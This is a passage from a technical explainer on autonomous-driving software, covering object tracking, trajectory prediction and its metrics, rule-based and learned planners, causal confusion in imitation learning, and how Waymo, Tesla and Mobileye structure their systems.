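| Pedestrians, standard score | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| Pedestrians, stricter score | 41.8 | 55.2 |

The filter and the transformer followed objects about equally well, but the transformer was much better at estimating how the objects moved. The filter had particular trouble with stationary objects, probably because small jitters in the detector's boxes looked like motion. Giving the transformer a longer memory raised its stricter score for vehicles from 37.7 with three past detections to 49.2 with twenty. The filter was better at estimating the speed of fast-moving pedestrians, with an average error of 0.18 metres per second against the transformer's 0.21, and it made fewer large errors in pedestrian speed.

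The transformer still outputs a readable position, velocity and acceleration for every track. But an engineer can't redo the calculation behind these values, and the transformer doesn't output their variances, as a Kalman filter does.

Hybrid trackers still use recurrence. *CDKF-Track* (2026), a tracker for vehicles that share their detections, keeps the filter's cycle of prediction and correction but learns the motion rule and the gain. In the cyclist example, an engineer could still read the 10.0 and the 11.6, but the gain of 0.8 would come from a network instead of from two stated variances. Many transformer predictors are also recurrent in a looser sense, because they feed each step of a forecast into the next.

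### Several futures, and road users who react to each other

If the pedestrian at the van may keep walking or stop, a network trained to give a single forecast with the smallest average error will tend to place her between the two positions, where she would be in neither case. Predictors therefore give several possible paths with probabilities. *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (2018) did this by forecasting a path for each class of manoeuvre, while *MultiPath++* (2021) gives a weighted mixture of possible positions at each moment.

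*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) borrows the method of language models, which produce a text by choosing one word after another. Its transformer chooses small movements from a list of 169, twice a second. All the modelled road users move at the same time, and each movement depends on what all of them have done so far. The software repeats this process many times and groups similar results. If a pedestrian keeps walking in 48 runs out of 64, that future gets a probability of about 0.75. This probability measures how often the network produced the outcome and includes no reason for it.

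Forecasting everyone together matters because road users react to each other. Suppose recordings show a pedestrian and a car reaching a crossing at the same time, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts give each a 50% chance of going. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although neither ever happened in the recordings. Seff and colleagues call separate forecasts "insufficient as inputs to a planning system". Ettinger and colleagues tested an LSTM that ignored other road users, and 27.9% of its most likely paths for vehicles overlapped with another road user's position at the same moment.

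A joint forecast can be right without capturing cause and effect. If two cars in a queue brake, a predictor may learn that they tend to brake together but not that the first makes the second brake. In MotionLM, later movements can't influence earlier ones, which removes some of these false patterns, but Seff and colleagues don't claim that the network learns causes. This limits how far a planner can rely on such predictors to forecast how a pedestrian would respond if the car slowed down.

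### A good average and a dangerous miss

Researchers score predictors against what road users did next in a recording. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast positions ŷ and the actual positions y over T moments, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

When a predictor gives several futures, the usual versions of these measures, minADE and minFDE, use only the one closest to the actual path. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted future ends close enough to the actual end point, typically within 2 metres, according to *SAIL* (2026).

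Two hypothetical predictors each give a four-second forecast for 100 pedestrians. For 99 of them, Predictor A has an ADE of 0.2 metres and an FDE of 0.3 metres. It forecasts that the last one will wait at the kerb, but she walks into the road at 1.5 metres per second. After one, two, three and four seconds, she is 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 metres from her forecast position, so the ADE for her is 3.75 metres. Predictor B correctly forecasts that she will walk, and has an ADE of 0.3 metres and an FDE of 0.45 metres for all 100 pedestrians.

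| | Mean ADE | Mean FDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.24 m | 0.36 m | 1% |
| Predictor B | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 0% |

A scores better on both distances, although its one error is the only one that could kill someone. Altché and de La Fortelle noticed a milder form of this problem in their own results. Their average error mostly reflected steady driving, so it gave little sign that the network sometimes reacted late to a lane change.

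The miss rate reveals A's error here, but it wouldn't if A also gave a 1% probability to a future in which the pedestrian steps out. The scoring would pick that future as the closest, and the miss would disappear. A planner that ignored such unlikely futures would still drive on. Ettinger and colleagues warn that minADE "artificially improves" with the number of guesses, and propose a score that penalises confident wrong forecasts.

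The tolerance can also hide errors. For forecasts eight seconds ahead, Ettinger and colleagues allow an error of 3 metres sideways and 6 metres along the direction of travel, and half as much for anyone moving at walking pace or slower. If the predictor expects a pedestrian facing the road to stay at the kerb, the pedestrian could be 2.9 metres into the lane eight seconds later and the forecast would still count as correct.

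An assessor also needs separate results for rare and difficult scenes. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the LSTM's miss rate for pedestrians was 13% on the standard set and 89% on a set of pairs of interacting road users, where an error about either road user counts as a miss. *SAIL* separately reports errors for the worst 1% to 5% of cases. Such results help only if the test data include the scene in question. Waymo's errors around school buses followed a change in prediction.

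Benchmarks usually give predictors cleaner data than a car has on the road. Ettinger and colleagues produced their tracks after the drives, with software that could use later sensor data to correct earlier positions. It is also uncertain how far better forecasts lead to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their networks to plan the car's own path and tested them in closed-loop simulation, where some of the simulated traffic responded to the car. Networks trained with more computation had lower forecasting errors and failed less often, either by colliding or by making much more or less progress than a human driver. Earlier studies that compared networks of different designs had found no such link between forecasting and driving performance. Forecasting scores are therefore better evidence for ranking versions of one design than for choosing between designs.

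### Learned object vectors

The predictors described so far mostly receive attributes that people chose, such as an object's position, heading, velocity and size. These attributes can be much the same whether a pedestrian is watching the traffic or her phone. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this limited input may help explain why their networks' gains began to level off. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, similarly says of driving in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

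*MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) describes software that learns in training what to record about each object. The software divides the lidar points into detected road users, unlabelled objects and 10-metre squares of ground. It uses an image network, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures, to turn the camera images into features. It then matches these features to the lidar points and combines the features that belong to each object. Another network adds the object's shape and its history over the past second, and outputs a single vector, or embedding, for the object. The embedding may reflect details such as which way a pedestrian is facing.

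MoST adds these vectors to the hand-chosen attributes. This reduced the average error of the closest of six forecasts from 0.58 to 0.55 metres and raised a score that also takes confidence into account from 0.411 to 0.438. The gain in the second score almost vanished when Mu and colleagues removed the vectors for unlabelled objects, but fell only a little when they removed those for detected road users. They suggest that a box is usually enough to forecast how a road user will move.

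The vectors also made the predictor less dependent on the detector. When Mu and colleagues randomly deleted half of the detected road users from its input, it did about as well as an ordinary predictor with the complete list. But real detectors tend to miss people who are small or partly hidden, and the sensor data on them is also poor, so the benefit on the road may be smaller.

This robustness makes the system harder to inspect. When the predictor uses hand-chosen attributes, an assessor who finds no record of the pedestrian in its input knows that it had no information about her. If it uses learned vectors instead, they may contain information about her even without a separate record. An assessor can also rule out the colour of her coat as a direct influence on the forecast if the hand-chosen attributes don't include clothing. A learned vector may include the colour, and the assessor can't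 tell from its format whether it does.

Vectors also make tests harder to set up. With an object record, an engineer can test whether a pedestrian's speed affected a forecast by changing that value from 1.4 to 0.7 metres per second and running the predictor again. No one knows which numbers in a vector to change to make the pedestrian look the other way, so the engineer would need new camera and lidar data. Mu and colleagues list the ease of rearranging boxes among the advantages of the older format and describe the intermediate results of fully end-to-end systems as "far more difficult to validate and inspect".

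Waymo has not said whether its fleet uses MoST, and Understanding AI only suspects that it uses something similar. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a presentation by the company's head of machine learning platforms, shows "objects, sensor embeddings" as inputs to the part of the system that forecasts what other road users will do. Waymo says that the readable objects make it possible to check the system's output while the car is driving. The objects can show that the system detected a pedestrian and estimated her speed correctly. But the system may have relied on the embeddings to predict that she would stop, and a correct object entry wouldn't explain that prediction.

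## Planning: hand-written costs, imitation and reinforcement learning

If the predictor gives the pedestrian at the van a 75% chance of walking on, the planner still has to choose the car's speed and path. Readable rules have lasted longer in planning than in perception because an engineer who already has the position and speed of everything near the car can write down much of what good driving requires.

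### Candidates, costs and weights

A classical planner generates candidate trajectories, calculates a cost for each and picks the one with the lowest. Some planners use scores instead and pick the highest, which is equivalent. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a compact example called PDM-Closed. It searches the map for a chain of lanes that follows the route, then proposes 15 trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates four seconds of driving for each proposal, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity. It scores the results for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard instead.

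The speeds come from a formula more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* a safety margin. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and with a gap of twice the safety margin accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 of its maximum. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, its acceleration is −0.06 of the maximum and the car starts to slow down.

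The scoring weights are just as visible. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives time to collision a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. It then multiplies the weighted average by separate scores for collisions, leaving the road and driving against the traffic, so a trajectory that gets zero on any of those three scores gets zero overall.

When such a planner does something odd, an engineer can print the terms for the chosen trajectory and the runner-up and see which term decided the choice. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (2023) argues similarly that, with rules, developers can take an example of bad behaviour and say which rule failed and why.

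### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Suppose a puddle covers the car's lane. The car can drive through it or go around it by using the oncoming lane for a few seconds. An engineer gives discomfort a weight of 1 and must choose a weight for leaving the lane.

| | Discomfort | Lane departure | Total with lane weight 5 | Total with lane weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
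| Go round | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The car drives through the puddle with a weight of 5 and goes around it with a weight of 2, and the choice changes at 3. This faithfully explains the decision, and anyone can check it by hand.

It doesn't show which weight is right. Going round the puddle is sensible on a straight, empty road but could kill someone on a blind bend. A weight of 2 sends the car into the oncoming lane in both places. The engineer can add terms for visibility and the depth of the puddle, but each new term needs a weight that works alongside all the others.

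The puddle example comes from a talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) argued that "codifying human values is really difficult" and gave this as a reason for Tesla's move to a single trained network. Even the moment to start braking for an obstacle depends on speed and on what passengers find comfortable. In two of his other videos, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road, and reverses to drive round geese that are standing still. In a written version of the argument, reported by Teslarati, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and said that a network trained on human driving learns values that match people's.

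The argument is convincing against a short list of fixed weights, but it is less clear how often the exact weights matter. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled their weights for time to collision and progress, their planner's score on a standard benchmark changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100. But that benchmark consists mostly of ordinary traffic, where good candidate plans tend to be similar, so the result is little evidence of how much the weights matter in situations like a puddle on a blind bend.

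Elluswamy's second step, that a network trained on human data learns human values, is weaker. A trained network also trades discomfort against the risk of entering the oncoming lane, but nobody can read the rate at which it does so. Human drivers also speed and follow too closely, and a network can learn those habits as easily as it learns to wait for chickens.

### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a planner to do what human drivers did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network receives a recorded scene and outputs an action or a trajectory, and the loss measures how far this differs from the driver's. Engineers don't have to specify how strongly the car should avoid things such as puddles, and a company with many cars can collect recordings cheaply.

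Imitation learning is limited because its recordings only cover situations that human drivers got into. Suppose a small steering error leaves the car 20 centimetres closer to the kerb than a person would drive. Few recordings show how to steer back from there, so the next error is likely to be larger and to take the car somewhere with even fewer recordings. Dauner and colleagues show this happening in simulation to a simple learned planner called PDM-Open, which is extrapolating its own errors within half a second and eventually leaves the road.

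Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the network makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the human expert encountered. Let T be the number of steps, each of which can cost at most 1. Then

expected cost ≤ expert's cost + εT²

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because in the worst case one mistake makes every later step go wrong too. The first mistake happens at any given step with a probability of about ε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a mistake at step 1 can spoil 100 steps, one at step 2 can spoil 99, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps in the worst case is 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5. The bound is a little looser, at εT², or 10. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be εT, or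 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the bound to 40, but raises the number without compounding only to 0.2.

This is a worst case, and the extra cost is much lower for a car that drifts and then recovers. Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The partly trained network drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the network trains again on all the data so far. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake at little extra cost. However, the partly trained network makes mistakes while it drives, which is dangerous on a public road.

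Later theory is less reassuring for cars. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and others showed that a different loss can remove the penalty for longer tasks when the network picks from a list of separate actions. The same approach doesn't carry over to steering angles, which vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look easy to control. Both results concern what can happen in some family of problems, so they don't predict how fast a particular car will drift. But they do mean that a low error on recorded driving doesn't guarantee good driving.

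### Braking for the wrong reason

An imitating network can also match the driver's action while responding to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, a network can get a low loss by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn from the pedestrian instead. Researchers call this problem causal confusion, and typically it makes a network drive worse when given more information.

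De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they displayed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen. The network that received the number predicted the expert's moves on recordings it had not trained on better than the network without it, but played worse.

In an earlier driving experiment in the game GTA V, researchers trained the same network with and without the car's recent path as an input. The version with the path predicted the expert's driving better, but it went about half as far and had 6.5 collisions on average against 3.4, though both figures varied widely. A planner needs some memory, but the last few seconds of the path also show what the driver was already doing, and a network can easily predict what the driver will do next by copying that.

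Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of this in CARLA, a driving simulator. In their recordings, a car that was standing still usually stayed still for the next moment, because it was waiting at a light or in a queue. Their network learned to link low speed with not accelerating, and sometimes stopped and never set off again. They called this the inertia problem, and it became more common as they added training data, probably because the extra hours contained more waiting and little that was new. Most of their best results came from 10 hours of driving, although they trained on up to 100. Making the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

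In the same experiments, Codevilla and colleagues trained one design repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and success rates in traffic differed by as much as 42%. One network tended to run into other vehicles, while another tended to stop when there was no danger. If a network sets off promptly after retraining, the new seed may be the reason.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent planner, SparseDrive, for causal confusion. SparseDrive is a public network that turns six camera images into a trajectory and keeps an internal list of the objects it has detected. The researchers deleted one object at a time from that list and measured how far the trajectory moved. They compared this with a hand-written estimate of whether the object could affect the car, based on the object's position, speed and type. Across 81 frames, objects that could affect the car had 9.5 times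 as much influence on the trajectory, on average, as objects that couldn't. In some frames, however, deleting an irrelevant object moved the trajectory as much as deleting a hazard did.

The average is encouraging, but bad planning in a single frame can cause a crash. The usual test would not have revealed the problem, because removing the irrelevant objects changed the standard measure of error against the human driver's path by less than 0.1 metres. However, the hand-written estimate gives a very low score to anything stationary outside the car's path, which would include a child standing at the kerb. A planner that slowed down for the child would appear confused by this measure, even though a careful driver would also slow down.

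Some developers hope that planners which reason in words will rely on the right causes. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained several vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, to consider, before choosing an action, what would have prevented an accident. The models became more inclined to stop or slow down, which can look like better understanding in a test made up of accidents. But hiding the object that caused the accident changed their decisions about as often as hiding an unrelated one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

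Other researchers try to remove false associations during training, as Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *CausalVAD*. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes much of this confusion to noise in human trajectories and trains its planner partly on the perception system's output instead. The planner did better than earlier ones on Bench2Drive, a difficult simulated test, with a mean success rate of 48.64%.

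### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of human examples. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. The action is what the car does next, such as applying a steering angle and an acceleration. After each action, the software computes a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Training adjusts the policy, the network that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.92 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of its full value.

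One way to do this is the policy gradient. The policy gives each action a probability, the software tries actions accordingly, and training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than average:

θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights and η is the step size, as before. R is the total reward that followed, and b is its average. The last term is the direction to change the weights to make action a more probable in state s.

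At the van, suppose the policy brakes in half its attempts. Braking always gets a reward of −1 for the delay. Carrying on gets 0 if the pedestrian waits and −10 if the car hits her. She walks out half the time, so carrying on averages −5, and the average over all attempts is −3. Braking scores 2 above that average and carrying on scores 2 below it, so the update makes braking more likely, even though nobody labelled it as the right answer.

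Reinforcement learning needs an environment that responds to the car. In a recording, the pedestrian is unharmed whatever the network outputs, so the reward can't depend on that output. Early attempts on real roads would injure people, so developers train in closed-loop simulation. This also helps prevent causal confusion, because a policy that waited for the dashboard light before braking would hit simulated pedestrians and lose reward.

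The reward itself still has to come from somewhere. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a Waymo study, used a deliberately simple one with two penalties. The first applies when the car is less than a metre from another vehicle:

R = min(distance − 1, 0)

Passing a parked car at 0.4 metres therefore gives −0.6. The second penalty is similar and applies when the car comes within a metre of the edge of the road. A car that sits still in the middle of an empty lane gets 0, the highest possible reward.

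A policy trained on this reward alone covered only 71% to 78% of the distance that human drivers covered on the same routes. The training had worked as designed, but the reward left out much of what people expect of a driver. It had no penalty for swerving or abrupt acceleration, and the policy did both. In one scene the car slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

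Lu and colleagues' solution was to add the imitation loss to the reward, so that human recordings guide ordinary driving and the penalties matter most in rare situations. They used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and counted a failure whenever the car collided or left the road. A separate network picked out the 1% of scenes most likely to end in a collision or near miss. These are the results after training on the hardest 10%:

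| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the next best method, closed-loop imitation, which trains in simulation until the situations the car gets into resemble those of a human driver. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did at least as well as the combined method and got further. The reward therefore helped mainly in rare, dangerous scenes, where there are few human examples to copy.

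Adding a small reward for progress made the combined policy cover more ground with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the policy worse. The engineer therefore still has to choose weights, as with hand-written costs. An engineer can see a bad weight among the numbers a cost-based planner uses for each decision, but a trained policy doesn't contain that weight as a separate number.

Policies also pick up the faults of the simulator they are trained in. In this study, other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues found that in 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures they examined, another vehicle had driven into the car after the car left its recorded path. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases, so the failure rates partly reflect flaws in the simulation.

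### Working back from driving to cost

If people can't write the costs down, software may be able to infer them from how people drive. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost or reward under which the recorded human choices score best. If a driver goes round the puddle in the table, going round must have had the lower cost, so 1 + w < 4 and the lane weight w is below 3. If another driver goes straight through a shallower puddle with a discomfort of 2, then 1 + w > 2 and w is above 1. Any weight between 1 and 3 fits both drivers, and more recordings may narrow the range.

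A third driver meets a deep puddle, with a discomfort of 4, on a blind bend and stays in the lane. This requires w to be above 3, which contradicts the first recording. No single weight fits all three recordings, so the engineer learns that the cost needs a term for visibility. As long as people choose the terms, engineers can read the learned weights and use them to notice when a term is missing.

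A neural network can compute the cost instead, and may learn the effect of visibility without anyone specifying it. But the engineer no longer has a readable weight, and causal confusion can recur in the cost itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which software learned rewards for three robot tasks from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The learned rewards were causally confused even when people had compared many pairs. A cost learned from puddle recordings might, for example, depend on rain.

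### Rules against networks on the same test

In 2023 Dauner and colleagues compared the two kinds of planner on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding collisions. Most serious failures score zero. On 1,118 scenes with traffic that reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92, the plain IDM formula 77 and the best learned planner 72.

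Tests on recordings ranked the two planners in the opposite order. PDM-Open, the learned planner that drifted off the road, scored 86 for predicting the human driver's path and 54 for driving. PDM-Closed scored 42 for prediction and 92 for driving. PDM-Open made its predictions using only the car's own motion and the line of the lane ahead, without any information about other road users. Elluswamy has also warned that a network can look "amazing" on recorded data and still drive poorly.

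The result undermined the common claim that rules cannot cope with varied traffic, but PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and the test suited it. The planner's scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so it chose trajectories by nearly the same standard used to score it. It also received perfect information about nearby objects, and the simulated traffic followed the same IDM formula as its own speed control.

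Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenes. Le Large and colleagues' 2026 comparison also includes interPlan, a set of unusual scenes such as crashed cars blocking the road or a pedestrian crossing it where drivers don't expect one. All these scores are for reactive traffic.

| Planner | How it works | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
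| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recordings | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | FlowDrive with added rules | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW learned entirely by driving among simulated cars that were also learning, and saw none of nuPlan's human recordings. It beats PDM-Closed, while planners that only imitate still score below PDM-Closed. Planners that combine methods score best. PDM-Closed outscored FlowDrive* 62 to 39 in interPlan's dense traffic, but FlowDrive* outscored PDM-Closed 78 to 54 in the scenes with an unexpected pedestrian. Each type had only ten scenes, so these gaps are rough estimates. Even the best planner scored only 54 on unusual scenes, far below its 94 on ordinary ones.

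The ranking also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that vehicles controlled by IDM can react unnaturally. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with vehicles that had learned their reactions from data, rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) identifies a bias in the other direction, because some of nuPlan's measures compare the car with the recorded human driver and so penalise planners that don't imitate, however well they drive. A difference of one or two points between a rule-based planner and a learned one therefore doesn't show which is safer.

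An assessor can check the arithmetic behind each choice Mosaic makes between its two candidate trajectories, but the score doesn't show why the learned planner, a neural network, proposed its candidate. The car followed the network's trajectory in about 71% of time steps. In 52.6% of steps the two candidates scored the same and the software took the learned planner's by default, and in another 18.6% the learned planner's scored higher.

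## How Waymo, Tesla and others combine the parts

Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, and both say that neural networks choose the car's path. They disagree about whether those networks should rely partly on a human-readable list of objects. Neither company publishes the code or weights it uses on the road, so outsiders learn about the systems mostly from blog posts, talks and research papers.

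### EMMA, a prototype with almost no parts

Waymo's researchers tried a design much like the one Tesla describes. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text and images, to drive a car. EMMA receives video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions written as text. It outputs the car's next positions, also as text. An answer that starts "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" puts the car 0.83 metres ahead and a centimetre to one side, then 1.72 metres ahead. EMMA learns by imitation, from recordings of where the car went next.

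With a different prompt, the same EMMA network can list objects or trace lanes. It can also output a rationale before the trajectory. The rationale describes the scene, gives the positions of the important objects and what they are doing, and states one of 12 decisions, such as "keep speed, then brake". Waymo (2024) reported that including the rationale improved planning by 6.7%. In one demonstration, EMMA gave way to a dog in the road, although it had not been trained to detect dogs.

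Waymo didn't put EMMA in its fleet as it stood. The network handled at most four video frames at a time, which left it with little memory, and it couldn't use lidar or radar. Testing it in closed-loop simulation meant generating camera images for every moment, which takes far more computation than simulating positions. EMMA was also slow. A version that skipped the rationale and took other shortcuts produced three outputs a second, and a car at 25 mph travels 3.7 metres between outputs.

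EMMA was also hard to verify. It can output a trajectory without first detecting any objects, and Hwang and colleagues say that nothing guarantees its trajectories will agree with its detections, though they often do. EMMA could list the pedestrian at the van and still plan a path through her. Nor is there any guarantee that its rationale explains the trajectory. The trajectories were about as good when EMMA produced them before the rationale, which therefore couldn't have influenced them. Dolgov later told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale."

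### What Waymo describes in its fleet

In Waymo's December 2025 description, two parallel networks feed a third. The first, a sensor fusion encoder, handles fast reactions. The second is a vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini for scenes where geometry isn't enough. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the next lane is clear. The third network, the world decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. A separate layer of software then checks the trajectories.

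In August 2026 Waymo said that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning, so its own only supplies "hints". Waymo hasn't explained how the decoder weighs a hint against the sensor fusion encoder's output. If a car drove past a burning vehicle, an investigator would need to know whether the model had failed to supply a hint or the decoder had overridden one.

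The encoder passes on readable objects and road elements along with its embeddings. According to Waymo, the readable outputs allow efficient simulation and checks during a trip. In simulation, engineers can move a few objects without generating images. The readable outputs also make it possible to score driving in training. For example, Lu and colleagues used a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle, and a program can calculate that distance from two positions but not from an embedding.

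### Teachers, students and a critic

Waymo's largest models don't fit on the computer in a car. The company uses them as teachers for smaller student models, a process called distillation. In its usual form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs as well as, or instead of, the recorded answers. Suppose a recording shows that a pedestrian waited at the kerb. The recorded answer is simply "waited", but the teacher may give waiting a probability of 0.7 and walking 0.3, which tells the student that this was a doubtful case. A common loss for the student is

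L = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

Suppose the teacher gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the student gives 0.9 and 0.1, its loss is 0.76. If it matches the teacher, the loss falls to 0.61, the lowest possible value. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's uncertainty and its mistakes, but not the reason for the uncertainty. Waymo says that its students keep the teachers' "superior performance". It hasn't published how often the two disagree, or in which scenes, so an assessor would have to test the student directly.

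Waymo builds its simulator and an automated critic from the same underlying model as its driving software. The simulator Waymo described in February 2026 is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. It produces matching camera and lidar data for events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trains the driving software in simulation with reinforcement learning. The critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives to train the software on, and the critic then checks the corrected driving in simulation.

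Waymo says that without a good critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the driving software, the simulator and the critic share a model. If that model represents a child on a scooter badly, the driving software may misjudge her, the simulator may show her moving unrealistically and the critic may miss both errors. Waymo also uses rider feedback and human judgement, which could catch such a problem.

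### Tesla's single network

In his October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy described one large network that takes in camera video and other data and outputs the car's next action. Engineers can also train it to mark vehicles or road edges. These auxiliary outputs help with training and debugging, but the driving commands don't pass through them. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, also listed maps, navigation and audio among the inputs.

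Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces of data that a transformer processes. The output is about two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. He acknowledged that a network could learn false connections from so much input, such as braking because tree branches are shaking. To counter this, Tesla picks out rare and varied situations from its customers' cars for training.

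Elluswamy favors a single network partly because the interface between perception and planning loses information. If the detector gives the pedestrian at the van a confidence of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50, the planner receives no pedestrian, just as it would with a score of 0.01. If the score itself reached the planner, the car could slow down a little just in case. Elluswamy accepts that engineers can pass such probabilities between modules but thinks it works poorly in practice. Hwang and colleagues at Waymo made the related complaint that experts design these interfaces for particular situations and that the interfaces may adapt badly to new ones.

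This is a strong argument against a planner that receives only a list of objects. It doesn't rule out separate parts, because embeddings can carry the missing information between them, as they do in Waymo's design.

His other reason is predictable computing time. Hand-written software with many branches may take longer at a crowded crossing than on an empty road, and a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres in an extra 0.2 seconds. A network of fixed size does about the same number of calculations whatever the cameras show. But networks inside a modular system can also have predictable computing time, and Tesla's network would lose it whenever it generated reasoning before acting, which Elluswamy says it can do in difficult scenes.

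Each car has two main chips, and each runs a copy of the network, which protects against a hardware failure. But if identical copies receive the same images and one misses a pedestrian, the other would too. Elluswamy didn't explain what their cross-checks compare.

It is also not entirely clear how the network's output becomes a path. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for approval in Europe, describes a system with a neural network "at the core" and a trajectory based on "continuous probabilistic optimization". That phrase could describe the network itself or a further step that chooses between possible trajectories.

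### Why Mobileye and Aurora keep a readable stage

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has made the most detailed case against a single network, though it has a commercial interest because it sells the alternative. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who run the company and its technology, accept in *Autonomous decisions* (2024) that a readable list of road users and lanes leaves out part of reality, which causes an error statisticians call bias. A network without the list avoids that error, but it has more ways to match its training recordings by accident and then fail on new roads. This second error is called variance, and reducing it takes more data.

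One example is a farm vehicle, which cameras often record at the roadside but rarely directly in front of the car. A network trained only on driving commands learns almost nothing from the roadside recordings, because a vehicle there doesn't change how anyone drives. If the network must also label vehicles, it learns from both kinds of recording.

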